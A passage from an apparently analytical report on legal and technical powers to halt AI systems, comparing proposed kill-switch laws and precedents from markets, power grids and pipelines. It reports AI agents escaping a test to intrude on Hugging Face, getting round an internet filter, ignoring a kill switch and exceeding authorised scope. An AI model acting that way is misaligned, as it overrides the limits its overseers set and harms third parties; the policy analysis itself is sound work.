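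OpenAI's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would need no human decision. It repeated this goal in a 2 September letter to two members of Congress, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), but did not supply the logs of the July incident. Independent researchers could have used those logs to test the claim about being more than a day early.

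OpenAI already stops some customers' work automatically. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), when the monitor pauses a task that the Astra model is doing, someone using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may get a chance to review the action and continue, but a task that reaches the model through a company's own software stops. This is presumably because there may be nobody at a screen to ask. OpenAI acknowledges that these pauses will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. It tells software developers in its guidance that a flag means only that the agent's actions need review. A business that runs an agent overnight therefore needs to plan for the possibility that a false alarm will stop it hours before anyone notices.

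### Timed pauses in financial markets

Exchanges have long used halts that end after a fixed time. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, an episode known as the flash crash. At 2.45pm, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the most popular stock-index future for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

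The five-second pause was too short for anyone to investigate, but it gave buyers time to place new orders, and a shortage of buyers was the immediate problem. The pause covered only one market, though. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, and some sold for a penny.

The trading firm Knight Capital had no such pause on 1 August 2012. A botched software update made its system send millions of unintended orders from the moment the market opened, and the firm took about 45 minutes to stop them. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. At that rate, if the firm had given its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, it would have lost about $300 million by the deadline.

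Knight's system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had set them up as alarms or acted on them. Once the losses began, staff made things worse by removing the new software from servers where it was working correctly. The firm had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. An automatic halt at that limit would have triggered within moments.

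A badly designed pause can add to a panic. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker, a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day when it fell 7 per cent. The index reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, the second time within half an hour of opening. Regulators dropped the rule after four trading days.

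The usual explanation is that the two limits were too close together. After the first pause, another fall of 2 percentage points would halt trading until the next day, so investors hurried to sell first. The evidence is thin, because Chinese shares were falling for other reasons too. But American exchanges also pause for 15 minutes after a 7 per cent fall, and their next limit is at 13 per cent. They paused four times in March 2020, in a far worse crisis, and prices never reached the second limit.

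An AI developer's customers might behave like those investors. If the developer announces that it may suspend a model at noon, a bank could rush a day's payments through its agents by 11.30, with fewer checks than usual. A short pause without notice avoids this, but gives customers no time to switch to a fallback.

Trading resumes by default after a market pause, unless the fall is large enough to close the market for the day. The order against Fable 5 applied "until further notice", so that halt would continue by default. A time limit forces whoever wants a longer halt to make the case for it again. It suits dangers that are likely to pass or become clearer before it ends, but it would be reckless if the developer still had a known flaw to fix.

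### The time taken to call off a false alarm

At 8.07am on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a message to phones across the state saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. An employee had sent it during an exercise. The agency sent a correction to the same phones 38 minutes later.

The agency confirmed with the US military within about three minutes that there was no missile. It posted a correction on social media at 8.20, but many people sheltering in bathrooms and basements did not see it. It had no cancellation message ready for phones, and staff were unsure whether they needed federal permission to send one.

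A developer that wrongly halts an AI service could lose time in the same way. Its responders might establish in ten minutes that the alarm was false, then spend hours finding someone who could approve a restart or working out how to tell customers the service was safe to use. Those hours make a false halt more damaging, which raises the threshold for every future halt. Preparing the all-clear beforehand therefore makes it reasonable to halt sooner.

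## Who may order an AI to be halted

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the company's own staff decide whether an alarm is false. Few laws written for AI give anyone outside a company a say. The power to order a halt could go to the developer, the deployer, the company that runs the data centre, a minister or agency, a court, or a body independent of both industry and government. They know different things and would lose different amounts from a wrong decision, so they could respond differently to the same alarm.

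### What each decider knows and stands to lose

The break-even formula includes everyone's losses. In the earlier example, a wrongful halt cost $200 million, a justified one averted $20 billion in losses, and the threshold was about 1 per cent. Suppose the developer bears half the cost of a wrongful halt, $100 million in refunds and lost sales. In a disaster it can't lose much more than it is worth, and the victims bear the rest. If the developer would lose $3 billion in a disaster, its own threshold is 100 / 3,100, or about 3.2 per cent. It will therefore keep the system running when an alarm has a 2 or 3 per cent chance of being real, although a halt would be justified once everyone's losses were included.

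The developer can also be biased towards halting. If its contracts make customers absorb most of the cost of an outage, a halt might cost it only $20 million. If a disaster would cost it $10 billion, its threshold is 0.2 per cent and it will halt too readily. Whichever way it is biased, the developer knows best what the model is doing across all its customers, and it can withdraw the model within hours. It knows much less about what the customers do with the model's answers.

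A deployer knows its own operations. A hospital's security staff know that this morning's suspicious traffic is a test they authorised, and its doctors know which patients would be at risk if a drug-checking tool stopped. A deployer can also revoke an agent's credentials in minutes without asking anyone. But if an agent makes one odd payment at each of a hundred banks, each bank sees only its own, and only the developer is in a position to see all hundred. A deployer also bears nearly all the harm of its own halt and little of the harm that its agent does to strangers, so it will tend to wait too long, especially if it has no fallback. The EU's AI Act will require deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

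A data centre operator can cut the power at once but usually can't tell a dangerous agent from a busy one. It can see how much electricity and traffic each customer's machines use, but normally not what the model is computing. A wrongful halt would probably put it in breach of contract, while most of the damage from a missed alarm would fall on other people. It will therefore rarely act without being asked, and it is better suited to carrying out an order than to making the decision. Some operators have a further conflict of interest. Amazon, for example, runs data centres, invests in Anthropic and sells its own models, so people would question its motives whatever it decided.

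A minister or agency may have secret intelligence that no company has, for instance that a hostile state is using a model. On technical questions, officials depend largely on what developers tell them. They can act quickly, as in June, when the order came about a day after Jassy's call. They bear neither the customers' losses nor the victims', so they mostly weigh the blame they might face, and political pressure can push them to halt a model or to leave it running. In June the Trump administration halted two models on evidence it never published. In September, after the summer's incidents, Trump rejected industry leaders' calls for regulation and said the claim that AI would take over the world was a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An official with sole power to halt a model may use it too freely or too slowly,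 depending on the political climate.

The main reason to involve a judge is that judges have no stake in whether the system is halted. American courts can issue a temporary order within a day, and in urgent cases without hearing the other side, but a judge knows only what the parties present. Judges are also used to far stronger evidence than the break-even formula requires. The US Supreme Court held in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) that a preliminary injunction requires irreparable harm to be likely, not just possible. An official who told a judge that the probability of danger was 2 per cent would probably lose under that test, although the stakes in the example would justify a halt. Unless a statute sets a lower threshold, a court will tend to let the system keep running.

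An independent body, such as a licensed evaluator, could combine technical skill with some distance from both sides. But it knows only what the developer lets it examine, and the developer may be paying it. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. An evaluator afraid of losing a client will be slow to call for a halt, while one whose reputation depends on never missing a danger will call for too many halts.

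### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act is the most detailed American proposal for a shutdown power. Its sponsors, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced it in the U.S. House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such a system. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down.

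In an emergency, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could order a company to use that ability. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the developer would still carry out the order, because the bill gives the department no access to anyone's servers.

The order clause of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in a draft dated ten days before its introduction, applies only if the Secretary "determines that a covered incident has occurred". Such an incident can be any of the following:

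- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Most of the events on the list can happen before anyone is hurt, so the clause is less restrictive than it looks. For example, the Secretary would have grounds for an order as soon as a model hid an action from its monitor. But the Secretary could not act on a forecast, however well founded. If intelligence agencies learned that a criminal group was about to attack a power grid with a model's help, the Secretary could not use the clause to stop the model until it had done something on the list. MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*,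 a statement from a group that supports the bill, describes a wider power than the clause gives, one to act "in the face of catastrophic risks".

The definition also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The flaw in Fable 5 would therefore probably not have justified an order, since Amazon's researchers found it in a test. According to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), lawmakers cited the Hugging Face intrusion in support of the bill, but OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke in, so the exclusion might cover that too. The bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the agents were still in "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

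Under a separate clause of the bill, on rulemaking, the Secretary "shall consider" the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules on what companies must be able to do. The Secretary is also to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to a backup. These measures could apply before an incident, on "evidence of a credible risk" of one.

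The order clause contains no such duty. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which compares the halt with the incident, not with the harm the halt would do. Suppose two models hide the same kind of action from their monitors. One writes advertisements, and the other checks prescriptions in a thousand hospitals. Read literally, the clause allows the same order for both. A court might read "proportionate" more broadly, and a sensible Secretary would ask about the hospitals anyway. CISA works with the operators of critical infrastructure, so it would know whom to ask. But the bill requires consultation only with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom supervises hospitals or banks. Lieu and Moran could fix much of this by repeating the line about critical infrastructure in the order clause.

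The bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, which is slow for an emergency power. If the bill had been law in June, and OpenAI had recognised the alert of 27 June as a covered incident, its report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the intrusion into Hugging Face began.

A company that disobeyed an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep running. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take a company that disobeyed to court.

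### Other laws and proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but leave the decision to use it with companies. On 16 September Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to fast-track the bill, but Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it by objecting. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, and Kennedy answered that another study would only cause delay. A day earlier, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported that none of three AI bills in Congress had a timetable for a vote.

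The Frontier Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July, would allow a halt before any incident. According to WLRN, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive incident reports and license independent organisations to check developers. The Commerce Department would then have better information than it had when it issued the June order, and a legal standard written for AI.

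Anthropic has its own draft bill, which Politico made public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report a danger to the Commerce Department. The department would take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, and threaten at least $1 billion in damage or about 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other department could order a halt.

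A company that had just lost two products to an unexplained order has obvious reasons to want a judge involved. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls it a conflict of interest that the laboratories could pay the evaluators. Tom's Hardware notes that the draft permits this only if the payment doesn't affect the evaluators' independence, but that is hard to verify. The evaluators' 72-hour deadline is also a problem. In the previous section's example, all the damage occurred within a day, at least two days before that deadline would have passed.

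In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations from a panel of four: Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Jason Goldman and Gillian Hadfield. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, a developer would have to contain a problem as soon as it found one, and the state would step in only if there was a grave danger and the developer could not or would not act. A full shutdown would be the last resort, and an order would stay in force during an appeal. Developers would prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, and independent technical bodies would test the procedures regularly, partly to check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Developers would have 48 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophe.

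Almost any dispute could meet the condition that the developer "would not act", because a developer that thinks an alarm is false will refuse. Anthropic's refusal on 12 June would have met it. The decision would then depend on how large and how near the danger was. California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage, and the public evidence about Fable 5 does not show a threat of that size. An order would also have effects outside California, since a San Francisco company that shut down its model would cut off hospitals in Ohio and Germany. The proposal is not yet law. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly.

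In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with the help of the campaign group ControlAI. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment would let the Secretary of State order data centres in the UK to shut down, as a last resort, during an AI emergency. Because the data centres are in Britain, a minister could close them whatever the developer's nationality. But closing them would not affect a model running abroad, and it would cut off every unrelated service they host. The government rejected a kill-switch amendment to the bill.

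Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can make the request even if no incident has happened. The article does not mention disruption to critical infrastructure, although EU law requires all the Commission's measures to be proportionate. The power suits slow disputes about compliance better than emergencies, since the Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A developer could comply by blocking connections from the EU, which is much easier than checking every user's nationality.

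California's SB 1047, an older proposal that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt with disruption more directly. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, and would have made those same developers responsible for taking into account the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

| Law or proposal | Who decides | What must be true first | What they could halt | Main restraint on a needless halt | Status |
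|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | US Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident has occurred | Accounts, user access or the whole system | Order must be proportionate to the incident | In committee in mid-September 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developer | Developer sees a reason | Its own model | Developer's own losses | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September 2026 |
| Frontier Act | US Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | A company's AI development | The high trigger | Introduced in July 2026 |
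| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of about 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | A model's release or operation | Judge examines the evidence first | Draft |
| California's recommendations | Developer, then state officials | Grave danger that the developer cannot or will not contain | Training, agents, access or the whole model | Full shutdown only as a last resort | Not law; published in November 2026 |
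| Sobel's amendment | UK Secretary of State | AI emergency | Data centres in the UK | Last resort only | Government rejected a kill-switch amendment |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Measure is necessary and appropriate | A model's availability in the EU | General duty of proportionality | Law |
| SB 1047 | Developer | Developer sees a reason | Its own model | Duty to consider critical infrastructure | Vetoed in 2024 |

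The current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and the sponsors have to start again.

### When developers stopped on their own

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work in August and September 2026 without an order from anyone. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

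In late September OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool-using work by its most capable models. In its report, OpenAI attributed the pause to an agent that had got round an internet filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

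These halts delayed both companies while they were racing competitors, so they are evidence that a developer will sometimes stop without being forced. But the companies chose when to stop, how much to stop and when to start again. In July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after finding an intruder in its own systems. In September, it said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and OpenAI itself will decide when that condition is met.

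The companies also mostly stopped training, tests and a model that nobody had bought yet. A wrongful halt does little harm in such cases, so even a self-interested developer should have a low threshold for halting. The only comparable case with a product already on sale is Fable 5, which Anthropic refused to withdraw when officials asked. The refusal may have been right on the evidence, but it means that the voluntary halts are a poor guide to what a developer would do if thousands of paying customers depended on the model.

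### Leaving the switch with companies

Developers know the most about their systems and can act the fastest, which is a good reason to let them make the first decision. Kennedy's main argument for this is that he distrusts government with the power. "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch," he said, as quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* lends his worry some support. It reports that a federal judge found the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. A government willing to punish a developer for its speech might also invent an emergency to justify halting its system.

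But Kennedy's bill differs less from the AI Kill Switch Act than his warning suggests, because developers would operate the switch under both. The bills differ when an official believes there is a danger and the developer doesn't. Kennedy's bill would require developers to install a switch, but officials could not make a developer use it, even after an alert like that of 27 June.

The developer's switch may also fail. Tom's Hardware mentions an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a kill switch and got past several other safeguards before someone stopped it by hand. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told Politico that a kill switch was "not enough" and that the industry should focus on continuous automated monitoring. Microsoft's current chief executive, Satya Nadella, has endorsed switches under human control. Both can be right, since a halt requires both noticing the danger and having a way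 to stop the system.

### Giving the switch to government

The first argument for government control is that developers don't bear all the losses their models cause. If a model's agents harm companies or people who never bought the model, only a public authority has a duty to take that harm into account. An official can also deal with several developers at once and may know about threats they don't. A supporter of the AI Kill Switch Act, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, adds that no law currently guarantees the largest developers can shut down their own systems.

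Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, compares a switch to a car's brakes, which make it safe to drive faster. He expects developers that can stop their agents to ship sooner and win customers in riskier fields. That is a good argument for building a switch, but it applies less well to one that a minister controls, because a hospital deciding whether to rely on a model would also have to consider how often ministers might use the switch.

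A stronger argument for a statute is that the government has shown it can halt a model without one. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint about the June order, which is that the United States has enormous power over leading AI models and no coherent legal framework for when to use it. A statute with a clear trigger could restrict officials as well as empower them. However, the draft AI Kill Switch Act does not bar the Commerce Department from using export controls again, so an official who could not show that an incident had occurred might send another letter. Anthropic's draft is better on this point because it would require the department to go to a judge and would keep other agencies out of the process.

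The main objection is that officials will make mistakes about technology they don't run. The June order supports this, since the halt was much wider than the reported flaw required. California's plan partly answers the objection by letting the developer choose the remedy first, but state officials still judge whether it is good enough.

### Requiring two parties to agree

Requiring two parties to approve a halt prevents some wrongful halts but increases the risk of failing to halt in a real danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer would halt the system on 5 per cent of false alarms and an agency on 20 per cent. In a real danger, the developer would fail to halt it 30 per cent of the time and the agency 10 per cent, and their errors are independent. If either may order a halt, the system is halted on 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 24 per cent of false alarms and left running in 0.3 × 0.1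 = 3 per cent of real dangers. If both must agree, wrongful halts fall to 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 per cent of false alarms, but misses rise to 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37 per cent of real dangers.

The real result would probably be worse, because the developer's errors are not random. It is most likely to refuse when a halt would cost it most, which is also when outsiders most need the power to order one. Requiring its consent gives it a veto in those cases. If two parties must agree, both should come from outside the company, such as an agency and a judge, with the developer free to argue its case. The two parties also have to examine the evidence separately, because a second official who only confirms that the first one signed the order protects against forgery but not bad judgement.

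Under Anthropic's draft, a halt requires the evaluator to report, the department to apply and the judge to agree. If each acted correctly in 90 per cent of real dangers, independently of the others, all three would do so only 73 per cent of the time. The requirement protects against wrongful halts, but failing to halt the system in the other 27 per cent is a serious drawback unless somebody can stop it while the case is being prepared.

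Lawmakers could set different rules for short and long halts. In the earlier example, a one-hour halt cost $10 million and a full halt $200 million. If either party may halt the system for an hour but both must agree to extend the halt, the initial halts cost an average of 24 per cent of $10 million, or $2.4 million, per false alarm. If either party could order a full halt alone, the average would be $48 million. The two-stage rule works only if the parties can learn enough in an hour to agree. It also needs a limit on repeat orders, or one official could extend the halt alone by renewing it every hour.

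Requiring several parties to agree makes it harder to halt an AI system but easier to prevent one from starting. Slashdot, a technology news site, describes a 2024 proposal under which several parties would have to sign off on a risky AI training run. If everyone must agree, any one of them can prevent the run. That suits training, which can usually wait a week, better than it would suit a service that a hospital is already using.

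### Whether anyone needs the power

Some critics think that governments need no new power to halt AI. The Washington Examiner article, for example, argues for testing and resilience instead. Marlin, a critic quoted by Computer Weekly, says that an order to halt AI would not stop criminals, who can run open or foreign copies of a model, and that it therefore "controls providers, not crime". He also says that detection is the real bottleneck, and that nobody has settled who would make the decision, how quickly, or what would follow if a mistaken shutdown hit an essential service. Paul worries that an open-ended mandate would reach ordinary software.

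The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses Paul's concern, because its $100 million and $500 million limits exempt small developers. But the limits protect his doctors less than they appear to, because a small company's prescription tool may run on a large developer's model and would stop working if the Secretary halted that model.

Marlin is right that an order would not reach a criminal's private copy. But OpenAI's agents in July ran on OpenAI's own systems, and the company could stop them once it decided to. In a case like that, a power to order providers to halt an AI would be useful if the provider were slow or unwilling. Marlin's point about detection is harder to answer, since no official could have ordered a halt on 27 June without knowing about the alert. But that point supports short reporting deadlines at least as strongly as it counts against a shutdown power.

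Existing law, pressure from customers and the developers' own caution may also be enough without a new shutdown power. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work in August and September, and Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours. This position is more convincing for tests and training than for models that customers already depend on. It also leaves officials able to use export controls without having to consult the people who run hospitals or banks before an order takes effect. Anyone who opposes a new shutdown power because officials might misuse it has the same reason to want limits on the power officials used in June.

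## Emergency powers over power grids, pipelines, networks and airspace

Most of the AI shutdown powers that lawmakers are debating have never been used. Grid operators, pipeline companies, aviation authorities and mine inspectors have had similar powers for years. Their records show who made each decision, on what evidence, how quickly, for how long and with what result.

### Cutting off some customers to save the rest

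Supply and demand on an electricity grid must match from second to second. If operators have no other way to relieve an overloaded line, they can disconnect some customers, which engineers call load shedding. In 2003, control room staff at an American utility could make this decision themselves, and industry rules gave them wide latitude to judge when an emergency had begun.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded in its official investigation, *August 14th Blackout*, that FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, could have averted the blackout of 14 August 2003 by cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. FirstEnergy had to make the cut before the relay on the Sammis-Star line tripped, just before 4.06pm. Its alarm software had failed shortly after 2pm, and its operators didn't believe their neighbours' reports of failed lines until 3.42pm, which left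 them about 24 minutes to act. They had no automatic scheme for cutting demand and didn't try to cut it by hand.

The blackout cut off about 61,800 megawatts, roughly 41 times as much as a 1,500-megawatt cut would have. If the harm is proportional to the power lost, the break-even formula makes the smaller cut worthwhile once the chance of a collapse exceeds 2.4 per cent. Channel Insider gives estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the cost of the blackout, so an unnecessary cut would have cost roughly $100 million to $240 million. The true threshold was probably lower, because some places waited four days for power and a planned cut could have ended that evening.

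Waiting also made the necessary cut larger, since the overload grew with each line that failed. But an operator who sheds load causes visible harm at once and can rarely prove that the cut prevented anything worse. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force thought fear of lawsuits or retaliation might make operators hesitate. It recommended legal protection for anyone who sheds load under approved guidelines, and asked regulators to say publicly that doing so is not a sign of failure. The industry's reliability council told FirstEnergy to be able to shed 1,500 megawatts within ten minutes of an instruction.

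Texas used the same power on a much larger scale in February 2021, when a winter storm disabled gas wells and power plants. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut up to 20,000 megawatts. The grid's frequency had fallen so low that many more plants would have disconnected automatically if it had stayed there for about five more minutes. The cuts prevented a collapse that could have taken weeks to repair.

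The utilities had planned to rotate the cuts so that nobody lost power for long. But the cuts were so large, and so many circuits served hospitals and other protected customers, that many homes stayed dark for days. Some utilities also cut power to gas facilities that nobody had registered as critical, which further reduced the fuel supply to power plants. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, mostly from cold. ERCOT was right to order the cuts, but the utilities were poorly prepared to decide where to make them.

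### California's preventive blackouts

In dry, windy weather, California's utilities may switch off power lines they fear will fail, because a broken line can start a wildfire. The state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, rejected one utility's plan for this in 2009, approved a version in 2012 and extended the rules to the other large private utilities in 2018.

The utility decides when to cut the power, because the regulator accepts that only the utility knows its equipment well enough to judge in real time. There is no set wind speed for a shutoff. The utility must reasonably believe that strong winds pose an imminent and significant fire risk, treat a shutoff as a last resort, and find that the benefits outweigh the danger to the public.

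In autumn 2019 the largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), was in bankruptcy, facing claims of around $30 billion over earlier fires, including the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. *Decision Addressing the Late 2019 Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (DeAngelis, 2021), a ruling that an administrative law judge drafted for the regulator, reports that PG&E cut off 735,440 customer accounts on 9 October and 967,700 on 26 October. Some customers had no power for as long as a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E should be fined $166 million for botched power shut-offs* (2020). In October and November the state's three big utilities made about 2.15 million disconnections, counting each time an account lost power. Nearly 77,000 of these affected people who depended on electricity for medical reasons.

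PG&E had much more to lose from a fire than from a blackout. California law can make a utility pay for a fire its equipment starts, even if the utility wasn't negligent. PG&E's five shutoffs that autumn cost it only $13.8 million in unsold electricity, or about $2.8 million each, and it could recover that from customers through later rates. So for PG&E's own finances, even a near-zero chance of a fire was enough to justify a shutoff.

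Suppose a shutoff would avert a net loss of $10 billion if a fire would otherwise have started. If PG&E had to bear the lost sales itself, its threshold for a shutoff would still be only a 0.03 per cent chance of fire. A customer's lawsuit put the public's losses from the shutoffs at $2.5 billion, or $500 million per shutoff. Counting those losses raises the threshold to 4.8 per cent. The plaintiff had an incentive to choose a high figure, but even a tenth of it would give a threshold of 0.5 per cent, far above PG&E's.

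The utilities' conduct fits this calculation. DeAngelis found that all three had largely failed to identify the dangers of a blackout, even the obvious risks that schoolchildren and people on medical equipment would face, and had not weighed them before cutting the power. According to the ruling, this may have led to more shutoffs than necessary.

However, the fire danger was real. After the shutoff of 9 October, PG&E's inspectors found wind damage to its equipment in more than a hundred places, and some of that damage could have started fires. Two weeks later PG&E switched off local lines in Sonoma County but left a high-voltage line running, because the forecast didn't meet its criteria for that kind of line. That line started the Kincade Fire, which destroyed 374 buildings. PG&E probably shut off too much that month in some places and too little in at least one.

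### What the regulator and the courts did

The California Public Utilities Commission responded within days. According to its *CPUC President Directs PG&E to Take Immediate Corrective Actions* (2019), the first large shutoff affected about 2 million people. The commission told PG&E to aim to restore power within 12 hours, down from the previous goal of 48, according to ABC7 News' *California Public Utilities Commission sanctions PG&E over power outages* (2019).

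In 2021 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) fined PG&E $106 million, mainly for failing to warn roughly 50,000 customers, about 1,100 of whom had medical needs. PG&E had already given customers $86 million in bill credits at the governor's request, so the net penalty was $20 million (CPUC, 2021). The fine gave PG&E a reason to warn people properly next time, but a utility could send every warning on time and still cut the power too readily.

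The regulator tried to fix that with a separate order. A utility may no longer charge customers for the revenue it loses in a shutoff until it shows that it has become better at weighing the harm. In the example, this raises PG&E's threshold from about zero to 0.03 per cent, which is hardly enough to change a decision. The order also requires utilities to quantify the harm to the public and explain their threshold in a report within ten business days of a shutoff. That may do more good, because outsiders can then challenge the figures.

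The $2.5 billion lawsuit, brought by a customer named Anthony Gantner, failed. Gantner argued that decades of poor maintenance had made the shutoffs necessary. He did not claim that they were unnecessary on the day or broke the rules. In *Gantner v. PG&E Corp*, Liu (2023) wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that the suit would interfere with the regulator's supervision, partly because a utility facing such damages might let them influence a decision it should make on safety alone. Liu acknowledged that some customers may get nothing, since the regulator cannot award damages, and referred that problem to the legislature. The opinion did not decide whether customers could sue over a shutoff that broke the rules.

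The case for protecting PG&E from blackout claims resembles the case for protecting grid operators after 2003, but the incentives were different. FirstEnergy's operators did too little, and fear of blame can only make that worse. PG&E already had a strong financial reason to cut the power, and the protection removed one of its few reasons to hold back. Legal protection for people who halt AI systems therefore makes most sense for those who would otherwise wait too long.

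### Federal orders with an expiry date

The US Energy Secretary can order emergency measures on the grid only after the president declares a grid security emergency. The president must do so in a written directive or determination that identifies the emergency, according to the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations. The emergency can be a cyberattack, a physical attack, an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm, or the imminent danger of one. The Secretary can then give orders to any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure, according to the copy of the statute on CustomsMobile.

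The U.S. Department of Energy (2018) set out the procedure for issuing emergency orders in a rule. The Secretary normally takes advice from a council within the department but can skip this step if time is short. An order lasts at most 15 days, and Utility Dive reports that the Secretary can reissue it only with the president's authorisation.

Under the statute, if a company prudently spends a lot to comply with an order and can't recover the money through its usual prices, the federal energy regulator must create a way for it to do so. Other electricity customers may end up paying. The provision doesn't compensate a factory that loses a week's production because of an order.

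No president had publicly declared such an emergency by the end of 2025, so these rules are untested. The government has often used an older power, which lets the Energy Secretary order power plants to run and requires no presidential finding. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes one series of these orders that was repeatedly renewed from June 2017 to March 2019, while a transmission project was under construction in Virginia. The shortest order the Service found covered four hours on each of two days during a Texas heat wave.

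In May 2025 the department used this older power to stop a Michigan utility from retiring a coal plant, a case that *The President and the Power Grid* discusses. The department renewed the order in August and November. An expiry date does little to restrain an official who can renew the order alone for the same reasons. The 15-day rule for grid security emergencies is stricter because the president must approve each extension, though a president who agreed with the Secretary could approve them indefinitely.

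### Pipelines and the problem of restarting

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Just before 5am on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the company's office network and told the control-room supervisor, who ordered a shutdown. Staff began it at about 5.55am and had stopped all 5,500 miles of pipeline by 6.10am.

The note proved that criminals had got into the office network, but nobody yet knew whether they could reach the pipeline's controls. The shutdown was reasonable at 6am because an intruder at the controls could have caused a spill or an explosion, while fuel can sit safely in a stationary pipe. Investigators later found no sign that the criminals had reached the controls, so the shutdown may have been unnecessary.

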